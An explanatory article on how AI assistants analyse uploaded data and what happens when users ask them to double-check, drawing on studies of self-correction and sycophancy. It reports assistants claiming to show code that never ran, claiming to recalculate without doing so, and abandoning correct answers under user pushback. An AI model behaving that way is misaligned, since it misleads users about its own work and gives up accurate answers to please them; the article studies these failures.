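# Asking an AI assistant to double-check its own data analysis

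## What people ask for when they ask an assistant to check its analysis

Users can upload a data file to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, ask a question about it in ordinary language and get a written answer, often with a table or chart. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text, which can include computer code. Many users then ask the same assistant to check its answer. They type "are you sure?", ask it to explain its steps, or repeat the question to see whether the number changes. These are all self-checks, requests for the model that produced an analysis to review, explain or repeat it. What a self-check can find depends on what went wrong, and therefore on how the assistant got from the question to the answer.

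### From a question to a number

Paul Bradshaw, who teaches data journalism at Birmingham City University, describes how AI assistants usually analyze data in *I tested AI tools on data analysis*, a 2025 test of four assistants on the Online Journalism Blog. The model writes code, mainly in Python, similar to what a person would probably write to answer the question. The platform runs that code on the uploaded file, and the model puts the result into a sentence. Ordinary software does the arithmetic, which is usually right. The model makes the risky choices when it writes the code, because it has to decide which column to use, which rows to keep, and whether to add, count or average. It decides by predicting what the user most likely meant.

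Sometimes an assistant gives a figure without running any code. Bradshaw uploaded a file of about 10,000 rows on companies' gender pay gaps and asked ChatGPT what proportion of companies had a gap favoring women. ChatGPT answered 2,361 out of 14,036, or 16.8%, and offered to show the exact code behind the figure. No such code existed. The interface displays a code symbol under any answer that used code, and this answer had none. Each of the four platforms has a similar button or strip, which is better evidence of a calculation than the reply's wording.

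Where code did run, it calculated accurately, but it did not always calculate what the question called for. The file held both a mean and a median pay gap for each company. Asked for the "typical" gap, ChatGPT took the median of the mean gaps, while Gemini took the median of the median gaps. Asked which company had the biggest gap, none of the assistants named the firm where women's mean hourly pay was 549.7% higher than men's. The file records gaps in women's favor as negative numbers, so code that looks for the largest value ranks −549.7 last. Two companies tied for the biggest gap in men's favor, and three of the four assistants named only the one that came first alphabetically.

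When asked about football clubs, each assistant filtered the data differently. Gemini used an industry code for sports clubs, Copilot looked for "football club" or "fc" in the name, and ChatGPT's GPT-5 looked only for "football". Claude's filter also let in any name containing "limited", "plc" or "company", which hardly narrowed the list. None of these gave a correct answer. An older ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, asked how the file identified clubs, which was arguably the best response. Earlier questions also affected the answers. When Bradshaw asked Copilot about "all companies", it first calculated a figure for a single industry because the previous question had been about that industry.

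Mistakes like these are semantic errors, in which the code runs but uses the wrong column, filter, unit or definition. They are usually also silent errors, meaning the user gets a wrong result with no error message or other sign of failure. A visualization practitioner interviewed for *Vibe Analysis* (Spivak, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) described the most common problem as "a code that runs but gives some little bit of wrong results". The practitioner's examples were incorrectly grouped data and a default setting that a person would not have chosen.

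The models in Bradshaw's test are now well out of date, but the problem persists. *MUSE* (2026) presents a tool for monitoring data science agents and includes a user study in which 15 people built prediction models with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crashes and syntax errors were rare, even with the weaker model, but results that looked complete still contained many silent errors, such as questionable assumptions and unsuitable processing. Of the tool's automatic warnings, 56% concerned unverified schema assumptions, where the code takes for granted what a column means or contains. A warning marks a suspicious step that may not be an error, so this figure shows where to look but doesn't measure how often the agents were wrong.

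### An answer of 5 where the analyst wanted 2

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An online retailer wants to know how many of its products may have quality problems, so it wants to count the distinct products that customers bought in November and later returned. Each row of its data is one order for one product. The columns that matter are `order_date`, `sku` (a code that identifies the product), `quantity` (how many units the customer ordered) and `order_status`.

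An analyst named Alex uploads a file and asks, "How many items purchased within the month of November were returned to seller?" The assistant writes and runs code, explains its steps and answers 5. Alex reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the number. Two colleagues have done the same analysis themselves, one in a spreadsheet and one in Python, and both got 2. Alex discovers the mistake only by comparing answers and looking through a colleague's intermediate data.

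Two returned November orders are enough to reproduce both numbers:

| `sku` | `quantity` | `order_status` |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Returned to Seller |
| B | 2 | Returned to Seller |

Code that keeps the November rows marked "Returned to Seller" and adds up `quantity` gives 3 + 2 = 5 units. Code that counts the different values of `sku` in the same rows gives 2 products. Both versions run, and both fit a reasonable reading of "items". The answer 5 is wrong because it doesn't fit the purpose of the analysis, which Alex never typed into the conversation.

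A wrong method can also give the right number. Code that counts returned orders also gives 2, because each product appears in one order. If product A had been returned in two orders, that code would give 3, but the correct answer would still be 2.

Alex and his colleagues are hypothetical, but the mistake is real. Gu and colleagues gave Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data analysis tool at the time, questions that data scientists had written for ARCADE, a benchmark of data tasks. On this question, the tool counted units, which the researchers class as a misreading of the prompt. In their other tasks, it misread the data (for instance, it missed "Nivea Men" products when listing the top Nivea items) or set up the calculation wrongly.

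### Check this, explain this, run it again

Most requests for a self-check, however worded, amount to "check this", "explain this" or "run it again". The important difference is what new information each gives the model. A model given nothing new has only the earlier conversation to work from, and in Alex's case that conversation does not contain the fact needed to decide between 5 and 2.

Requests to "check this" include "are you sure?" and "double-check your work". On its own, such a request gives the model no new information about the data or the goal, only a hint that the user may have doubts. If the model changes its answer on that basis, the change is an intrinsic self-correction, a revision made without new information from outside. The model could also add 3 and 2 again and correctly report 5, without checking whether the analysis should have added those numbers.

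*MUSE* gives a worked scenario in which a sales manager wants to verify an R² score, a measure of how well a model's predictions fit the observed values. The tool offers several ways to check it, and he chooses to recompute the score because that seems quickest. He gets the same number and feels assured, although recomputing it tested only the arithmetic and not whether the model was sound.

The request is more useful if the assistant runs new code on the file. For example, a list of the returned rows would show Alex products A and B. That list is outside evidence, which is information the model did not generate itself. A known total or a definition from the data's owner would also count. But asking the assistant to "check this" does not guarantee that it will look at anything new. The file also can't show whether Alex wanted units or products.

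The assistant can also misread the request to check. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists work on their own tissue images with Claude Science, Anthropic's analysis workbench. One biologist asked it to check a segmentation, the step that marks out individual cells in an image. It returned static plots of flagged cells and their counts. Thirty seconds later the biologist said these weren't what was needed, and within four minutes was back in a separate image viewer, looking at the cells directly. The same biologist had asked about split nuclei, meaning nuclei with parts detached elsewhere in the image, and believed that Claude Science had looked for single nuclei cut in two.

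"Explain this" also gives the model no new information, but it can help the reader find a mistake. If the assistant explains that the code kept November returns and added up `quantity`, Alex can compare that with what the company wanted to know. The model lacks that fact, so Alex has to spot any mismatch himself. In the scenario, he had an explanation from the start and accepted the answer anyway. The model also generates the explanation, which may not match the code that ran. ChatGPT, for example, offered to show code that did not exist.

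"Run it again" can mean rerunning the saved code or asking the model the question again. Rerunning the saved code on the same file will always give 5. Asking again produces new code, which may take a different approach. In Bradshaw's test, Copilot miscounted the companies in one industry because its code missed entries that began with an invisible line break, but in another conversation it wrote code that got the count right. If asking again sometimes gives 5 and sometimes 2, Alex learns that something in the question or the method is open to doubt. If it gives 5 every time, that may be only because the model always interprets "items" as units, which would be a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats on every run.

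Users also say "run it again" when they want a change, such as a different threshold, another filter, or each product counted only once. The user is then supplying new information, which can be exactly what the analysis was missing, but a user who knows to ask for that correction has already found the error.

### Four outcomes and two rates

An answer is right or wrong before a recheck, and right or wrong after it. That gives four possible outcomes, shown here with the numbers from the returns example:

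| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Right kept (2 stays 2) | Right to wrong (2 becomes 5) |
| **Wrong before** | Wrong to right (5 becomes 2) | Wrong kept (5 stays 5) |

A wrong answer that changes to a different wrong answer, say from 5 to 3, counts as wrong kept, since the user is no better off. The gain from rechecking a batch of analyses is the number of answers that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong. Counting only the corrected errors can make a check look useful even when it breaks as many answers as it fixes. The user can see only whether the number changed, not which of these outcomes occurred. A wrong answer that stays at 5 after "are you sure?" looks the same as a correct answer that the model kept.

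Some checks only report problems and leave the answer unchanged. Their detection rate is the share of wrong analyses they flag, and their false alarm rate is the share of correct analyses they flag. An all-clear is a self-check that reports no error.

Neither rate means much without the other. A check that flags every analysis has a perfect detection rate but is useless. In an invented case, 20 of 100 analyses are wrong, and a check has a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It flags 10 of the 20 wrong analyses and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The other 82 get an all-clear, and 10 of those are wrong. An all-clear from this check therefore lowers the chance of an error from 20% to about 12%, and a flag raises it to about 56%. If the two rates were equal, the chance of an error would stay at 20% after either reply, however confident the reply sounded.

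Measuring either rate requires knowing the correct answers in advance. Researchers can arrange that in an experiment, but people who use assistants at work mostly cannot. Surveys of these users can therefore measure how often they ask for checks, but not how well the checks work.

### How common these requests are

Asking an assistant whether it is sure seems to be common. TELUS Digital (2026) polled 1,000 US adults who use AI assistants, and about 60% had asked something like "Are you sure?" at least a few times. Only 14% said the assistant had changed its response. Of those who had seen a change, 25% thought the new answer was more accurate, 8% thought it was less accurate, 40% felt it was the same as the original, and 26% could not tell which response was correct.

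The poll covers every use of an assistant, from recipes to tax questions, so it gives no figure for data analysis. Respondents answered from memory and gave impressions of accuracy, not measurements. If the 14% is a share of all respondents, as the press release words it, the opinions about changed answers come from only about 140 people. TELUS Digital sells data and testing services to companies that build AI, and presents the results as a reason to buy those services. Still, it is easy to believe the basic finding that many people ask this question.

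More experienced users describe other habits. In September 2026 Anthropic published *How people check Claude's work*, based on interviews with 129 people who had signed up for its courses on using AI. It found that 51% described checking Claude's output against something external, which could be source documents, tests, their own data, other people or, in ten accounts, a second AI system. The figure therefore combines checks against evidence about the world with checks against another model's output, and it does not show how many people asked Claude to review its own work.

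The participants were volunteers, and most of those who answered the survey questions had used AI daily for at least six months. Only 94 of the 129 finished the interview, and all accounts are self-reported. Anthropic makes no claim about how common the practices are among users in general. Among the 62 participants who named something that made checking difficult, the most common answer was a lack of expertise in the subject, not a lack of time. This suggests why someone might ask an assistant to check its own work, since a person who cannot judge the code may see few other options.

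Chat logs don't rely on people's memory. *The AI Fluency Index*, an earlier Anthropic report (2026), analyzed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced something like code, a document or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations gave more direction at the start but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or to ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points). Perhaps people question a product less when it looks finished. Users may also have tested the output somewhere else, which would not appear in the logs. Again, the sample was not specific to data analysis.

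There is much less evidence on people who work with data. In the closest interview study, Spivak and colleagues spoke to 18 data visualization practitioners in September and October 2025. About four ask the model to check its own work, three ask it for explanations, and eight start over when something goes wrong. Those who start over do so mostly to get a better result, and may not compare the new answer with the old one. To verify results, eight look for visible errors, five spot-check individual values, and five compare summary statistics with the source data. The interviewers warn against reading these counts as estimates for the profession.

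Few studies have directly observed analysts making these requests. Gu and colleagues watched 22 analysts verify AI-generated analyses but did not allow follow-up prompts, because they wanted to study how people use the code, explanations and data tables. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers re-prompt their assistants, consult other models and go back to sources, but their study, *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, excluded programming tasks.

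The closest thing to a direct record is the study of biologists by Hugie and colleagues. They logged 13 moments, involving six of the ten participants, when someone asked the agent to explain what it had done or was doing, and 29, involving eight participants, when someone asked it to rerun a step with changes. They had no separate category for requests to check. Claude Science also has a built-in AI reviewer that flags possible errors without being asked. Seven participants consulted it, on 18 occasions, but only glanced at it on 13 of them. All ten looked at the images themselves, on 101 occasions. Hugie and colleagues did not measure whether any of these checks caught a mistake, and their study covers one product in one specialized field.

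The experiment in *MUSE* addresses that question a little more directly. Five participants had buttons for asking about a step, verifying an output and revising the work. Over ten tasks they asked seven times, verified five times and revised ten times, though people presumably verify more often with a "verify" button than with a blank chat box. They made seven revisions in response to warnings about method, such as testing a model on a single split of the data. Warnings about what the data meant, the type of problem behind the answer of 5, led to two revisions and one question. Another five participants saw the same kind of warnings without the buttons. The group with the buttons found verification easier and trusted its results more. Each group completed nine of its ten tasks correctly.

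## Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation

Most tests of "are you sure?" and similar requests use math problems, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions, which have known right answers. The results range from large gains to the loss of more than half of a model's correct answers.

### Why the model may defend its answer or give way

A language model writes a reply by continuing the text of the conversation. When asked "are you sure?", it can work through the steps again and may find a mistake. But unless it runs code or looks something up, any change it makes is an intrinsic self-correction, based on the same information as the first answer.

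Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in the TELUS Digital paper *Certainty robustness*, explain how training could make a model react in opposite ways to the doubt implied by the question. Developers tune assistants with human ratings, and raters may prefer a polite apology and a new answer to a reply that defends the original one. A model tuned on such ratings will tend to change its answer. Its training text may also include conversations in which people answer "are you sure?" by repeating themselves more firmly, and a model that follows this pattern will defend its answer. The model can react either way without comparing its answer with the facts.

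Saadat and Nemzer did not test this explanation. They probably overstate it when they write that models have no internal measure of confidence, because earlier research they cite found that large models could partly predict which of their answers were correct.

The reasoning already in the conversation also affects whether the model changes its answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 problems in which two counters change over many rounds and asked whether one of them ends up above or below a threshold. They replaced the model's earlier answer with one they had written, then added a user message that questioned it or stated the opposite answer. When the earlier answer was correct but gave only a value and a verdict, the model abandoned it 17 to 32 percentage points more often than without pushback. When the answer included a full derivation, the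 increase was 4 to 6 points.

Sonnet was also less likely to give up a wrong answer under questioning when the answer came from a derivation with a mistake in one round. It still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% of replies to one challenge and 38% of replies to another, and it abandoned the sound derivation in 6% and 4% of replies to the same challenges. The effect was not clear on a new set of problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse when the user stated the opposite answer. A neat explanation above the 5 may still make a model more likely to keep that number.

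### Early results and disputed gains

By 2023, several papers had reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of these experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on grade-school math problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

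| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The results in the last column come from the earlier papers' method. The researchers compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as it was right, so the model reviewed only wrong answers. It therefore couldn't change a correct answer to a wrong one, and on multiple-choice questions it got another try at the remaining options. This method requires an answer key, and someone who has one has little reason to ask the model. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to change an answer, all the gains in the table disappeared.

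GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the math problems. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They attributed the steep drop in accuracy on everyday-knowledge questions to wrong options that seem somewhat relevant, which a model can easily switch to when asked to review its answer. More generally, they explained that the first answer is already the model's best response to the question, and that a request to review it adds no useful information but can make the next answer fit the question less well.

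A year later, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the research and found no major study that showed self-correction working on general tasks from prompts alone under fair conditions. Some studies had used the answer key. Others had started with a poor first prompt, which left easy improvements for the review to make.

One such case involved writing text that includes a given list of words. The Self-Refine paper reported that repeated review raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues then wrote a better first prompt, which scored 81.8 without review, and adding review lowered the score to 75.1. The same thing can happen in ordinary use. If Alex writes "check this, and count each product only once", the answer will probably change from 5 to 2 because of the counting instruction, which he could have put in his first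 message.

According to Kamoi and colleagues, models can usually correct an answer if they get reliable feedback, but have difficulty producing that feedback themselves. They make an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. One example is using arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. Another is listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

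Later results are more mixed than the 2023 title suggests. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested several review methods without outside tools and averaged the results over a range of models. Self-Refine raised accuracy on a set of hard math problems from 75.1% to 81.8%. Reflexion, which was designed to work with outside tools, lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems from 86.5% to 67.6%. On a coding test, one method raised scores by 4.3 points and another lowered them by 5.3. DeepSeek-V3, which had already been trained to check its work, stayed close to its starting scores on most tasks.

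The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A starting score below that suggests that the first prompt or the scoring lowered the models' initial accuracy. Kamoi and colleagues raised the same objection to the earlier studies.

### Large gains where an answer is easy to check

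In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the kind of task explains these differences. They gave five models six sets of tasks, with no outside tools or feedback, and compared each model's first answers with its revised ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after revision for the three sets that have definite right answers, one of which is split into two parts.

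| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| Reasoning, short answer | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
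| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

"Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three rows and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last, because Google withdrew the preview during the experiment.

Each logic puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the model has to find true and false values that satisfy every condition. Finding them can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the conditions one by one, which the prompt told the model to do. Revision corrected 17.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and made no right answers wrong. Mistral had the worst result, but revision still turned only 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong, though about half of its wrong solutions stayed wrong.

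On the other tasks the gains were smaller and less consistent. DeepSeek gained almost 12 points on the short-answer reasoning questions, while Gemini Pro gained 1.4. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, two models ended slightly worse than they began, and only DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite had statistically significant gains. The four outcomes explain these small differences. The first four columns are percentages of all the multiple-choice reasoning questions, and the last is the share of initially wrong answers that stayed wrong.

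| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right kept | Wrong kept | Share of wrong answers that stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 8.50 | 9.75 | 18.00 | 63.75 | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 21.75 | 52.25 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.00 | 3.25 | 35.75 | 54.00 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15.50 | 9.75 | 32.25 | 42.50 | 73% |
| Gemini Pro | 4.00 | 2.93 | 81.07 | 12.00 | 75% |

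When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "are you sure?", its accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%, although at least a quarter of its answers changed. Of all its answers, 12.75% went from wrong to right and 13.25% went from right to wrong. About 80% of the answers that were wrong at first stayed wrong (52.25% of all answers, out of the 65% that were initially wrong).

The repairs and breakages look balanced only because Haiku had more wrong answers than right ones. It repaired about 20% of its wrong answers (12.75 out of 65) and broke about 38% of its right ones (13.25 out of 35). In an easier batch with 80 right answers out of 100, the same rates would mean about 4 repairs and 30 breakages. The rates would probably differ, since models tend to change their answers less on easier questions, but a check that barely changes accuracy on hard questions may still lower it on easy ones.

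Gemini Pro was much steadier. It corrected 4.0% of all answers and turned 2.9% from right to wrong, so it lost only about 3.5% of its correct answers. But it was not much better at finding its mistakes. When it reviewed the 16% of answers it had first got wrong, it still got 75% of them wrong.

On the expert questions, Haiku kept only 2.5 of its original 11 points and gained 11 on other questions. This looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. The remaining three sets were word games, where results depended heavily on the model. In Wordle, Gemini Flash Lite's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 out of 1, while Mistral's stayed near zero. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

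Stav and colleagues also split the reasoning questions into 23 types and had two other language models rate how easy each type was to verify and how much reasoning it took. Types with higher ratings tended to gain more from revision, with a correlation of 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for amount of reasoning. Revision raised scores by 16.2 points on puzzles about who lives in which house, 10.1 on counting objects and 5.2 on questions about faulty data tables. It lowered scores by 4.3 points on movie recommendations and 3.4 on spotting sarcasm.

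These results may be better than an ordinary user would get. The researchers chose tasks where they expected revision to help, and their prompts were much longer than "are you sure?". For the reasoning and expert questions, the model wrote a critique and then a new answer. The researchers did not test code or data analysis, or compare revision with other ways of using the extra computing time.

The pattern might still apply to Alex, since the assistant could check the sum or the November filter much as it would check a logic puzzle. But a logic puzzle states every condition that a solution must meet, and Alex's question leaves out the one that makes 5 wrong. Finding out whether models catch semantic errors in code requires tests on code.

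### "Are you sure?" compared with "You are wrong!"

Saadat and Nemzer asked four models 200 math and reasoning questions. They then continued each conversation separately with two messages that people actually type, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!", so both messages followed the same first answer. The table gives the number of correct answers, with repairs and breakages in the last two columns.

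| | Request | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Are you sure? | 131 | 132 | 10 | 9 |
| | You are wrong! | 131 | 49 | 11 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Are you sure? | 169 | 174 | 7 | 2 |
| | You are wrong! | 169 | 166 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | Are you sure? | 133 | 67 | 6 | 72 |
| | You are wrong! | 133 | 114 | 11 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Are you sure? | 73 | 79 | 12 | 6 |
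| | You are wrong! | 73 | 77 | 18 | 14 |

"You are wrong!" led the four models to correct more wrong answers than "Are you sure?" did (51 against 35), but also to abandon more correct ones (151 against 89). Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounts for most of the increase in abandoned answers. It mostly kept its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", but gave up 93 of 131 when told "You are wrong!" GPT-5.2 lost more correct answers after "Are you sure?" (72) than after "You are wrong!" (30). Gemini 3 Pro changed little after either prompt.

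A gentler wording is therefore not always safer. The two messages also make different claims. "You are wrong!" would be useful from someone who knew the answer, but here the researchers sent it after both right and wrong answers. In ordinary use, a model can't distinguish a user who has checked the answer from one who is just trying out the message.

Saadat and Nemzer also sent a third message asking the model how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 100. A model earned that many points if its answer was right and lost that many if it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13,795 points, which Saadat and Nemzer took as a sign that its confidence matched its accuracy. But Gemini gave 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, and a model with the same answers that said 100 every time would have scored 13,800. So the score isn't evidence that Gemini's stated confidence would help a user tell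 its right answers from its wrong ones.

The test had no control condition in which the model answered again without being challenged, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Huang and Zhang included this control by replaying the same conversation with and without the user's pushback and asking for the answer again in both cases. On the longest counter problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers even without pushback.

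Without pushback, 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies showed any new calculation. With pushback, the share rose to 70% to 91% for four of the six polite wordings, and 85% to 94% of the replies with new calculations ended with the correct answer. Sonnet gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Haiku mostly changed its answer without recalculating. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, 98% of Haiku's replies without visible calculation switched to it, and Haiku abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

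In one exchange, Haiku had worked through 54 rounds and ended on the correct side of the threshold. After the pushback, it said it was recalculating, but it showed no work and gave a new value that was wrong. It therefore helps to check that the assistant actually shows its recalculation. Both models ran with little or no extended reasoning, so they might do better at other settings.

### Whether it matters whose mistake it seems to be

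When a model reviews its own answer, the conversation labels that answer as the model's. Several experiments have tested whether this label makes mistakes harder to catch. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In the simplest case, the error was the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. One model corrected the mistake when it appeared in the user's message but not when it appeared in its own reply.

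Tsui calls the difference a self-correction blind spot. Suppose a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message, but from only 28 of the same errors in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained specifically in step-by-step reasoning. The models could correct many of these errors, but did not when the errors were presented as their own.

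That figure comes from errors that Tsui planted, so it doesn't show how often models miss their own mistakes in practice. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these, and may have been unable to catch many of the others no matter whose errors they were said to be. The blind-spot test also differs from asking "are you sure?" because the model was continuing its own unfinished reply, and no user asked it to check anything.

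Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The examples used to train ordinary assistants rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it, while those used to train reasoning models contain many such corrections. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the problem is probably smaller in assistants that reason before they answer.

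In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real request for review. They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning and point out anything wrong. In other runs, they also repeated the statement word for word as a user message, a tool output or a note in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 combinations, at least one of these repetitions made the model reject the statement significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, rejected it in 40% of cases when auditing its own reasoning and in 90% when the statement also appeared as a user message.

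Repeating the statement within the model's own reasoning made little difference, so the change of label seems to matter. General warnings didn't help much either. On one set of math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the false statement in 16.7% of cases after the ordinary request to audit, 3.3% with a warning that previous thoughts might contain errors, and 0% with a warning about the arithmetic. Telling the model to restate each intermediate result and then verify it raised the rate to 23.3%, while presenting the statement as a memory note raised it to 70%.

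But Chen and colleagues counted only whether the model said the statement was wrong. Final answers improved little, because models often worked out the right result without mentioning the mistake. The researchers also selected problems where the model had failed to correct the statement unprompted, so their percentages don't describe everyday use.

Alex could use an outside label by quoting a step back to the assistant as a claim to examine, such as "The number of items returned is the sum of `quantity`". This gives the model a specific claim to accept or reject, which "are you sure?" does not. But Alex would have to choose the right step first, and he would still need to say what the company means by "items". Moving the whole analysis into a fresh session is another way to remove the label, but it also changes other things.

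Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, found a related bias when the first answer was right and the new argument was wrong. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions, then saw a plausible argument for a wrong option. They abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. When the prompt said that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session, every model abandoned correct answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Models seem to be less critical of text attributed to them, so they may leave an error alone or accept a bad argument. Asking a model to criticize its answer before revising it could therefore be risky, because a persuasive but mistaken criticism may lead it to abandon a correct answer.

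### How the wording changes the reply

Requests that seem to mean the same thing can have different effects. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo, and all three lowered its accuracy. On everyday-knowledge questions, the model's first answers were 84.0% correct. Accuracy fell to 81.5% after one review with a prompt that said the answer could be either correct or incorrect and asked for any serious problems, and also with a prompt that asked the model to verify the answer and explain. It fell to 74.5% with a prompt that told the model to decide whether the answer was correct and, if it was wrong, to find the problems. On math problems, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0%, 91.0% and 90.0%, respectively. The first prompt, which tied for the smallest drop on the knowledge questions, caused the largest drop on math.

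Whether the user questions an answer or suggests another one makes a larger difference. Huang and Zhang compared the two on moral questions, measuring only whether the model changed its verdict. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13 points for the opposite opinion and 22 for mild questioning. A model's response to "are you sure?" is therefore a poor predictor of its response to "shouldn't it be 2?".

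A suggestion also makes agreement harder to interpret. If Alex proposes 2 and the assistant agrees, he can't tell whether it found a reason or just accepted his number. The effect of both kinds of pushback was close to 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers already varied between attempts.

The wording of a follow-up helps most when it adds information. In the conversation about the returned items, for example, "I meant different products, not units" supplies the missing fact. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions that models made with and without the user's feedback on a faulty response. In realistic conversations, the larger of two models fixed the problem in 70% of cases on its own and in 89% with the feedback. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. Even good feedback does not guarantee a correct revision.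 *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models sometimes fail to use it fully, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

Without such a fact, a changed answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, GPT-5.2 switched 78 answers between right and wrong when asked "Are you sure?", and 72 of them had been right at first. Gemini 3 Pro switched only nine in this way, and seven of them had been wrong. The two models showed opposite patterns, and few users will know which one their model follows.

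If Alex's assistant changes its answer from 5 to 2, he can ask what the new code counts. It may count distinct values of `sku`, which is what the company needs, or it may count returned orders, which give the right number here only by coincidence.

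## Whether a self-check finds a misread question or dataset

A self-check can only find mistakes that show up in the conversation or the data file. Many semantic errors do, but the one behind Alex's answer of 5 does not.

### What it takes to see an error

The easiest errors to find are visible in the code. If a user asks about November and the code keeps October, a reviewer can see the mismatch by comparing the two. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of faulty database queries, includes a similar example. A user asks for students who have no friends, but the query uses `INTERSECT` instead of `EXCEPT`, so it returns the students who do have friends.

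Reading the code can even reveal a mistake that doesn't show in the result. For example, the code might get the correct answer of 2 for Alex by counting returned orders. Liu and colleagues define semantic errors to include queries like this, which give the right result on the current data but could fail on other data.

Other errors are visible only in the data. Liu and colleagues found a query in an older benchmark that looks for a student called "timmothy", but the database stores the name as "Timmothy". The negative numbers in Bradshaw's pay gap file caused a similar mistake. A reviewer who only rereads the code could easily miss both.

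The last kind of error is not visible in the code or the data. The table gives one example of each kind for the returns analysis, and the first two examples are invented.

| Where the error shows | Example | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the code | The code keeps October orders, but the question says November | The question and the code |
| In the data | Some rows say "Return to Seller", so the filter misses them | The question, the code and the file |
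| In neither | The code adds up units, but the company wants products | Someone who knows what the company means by "items" |

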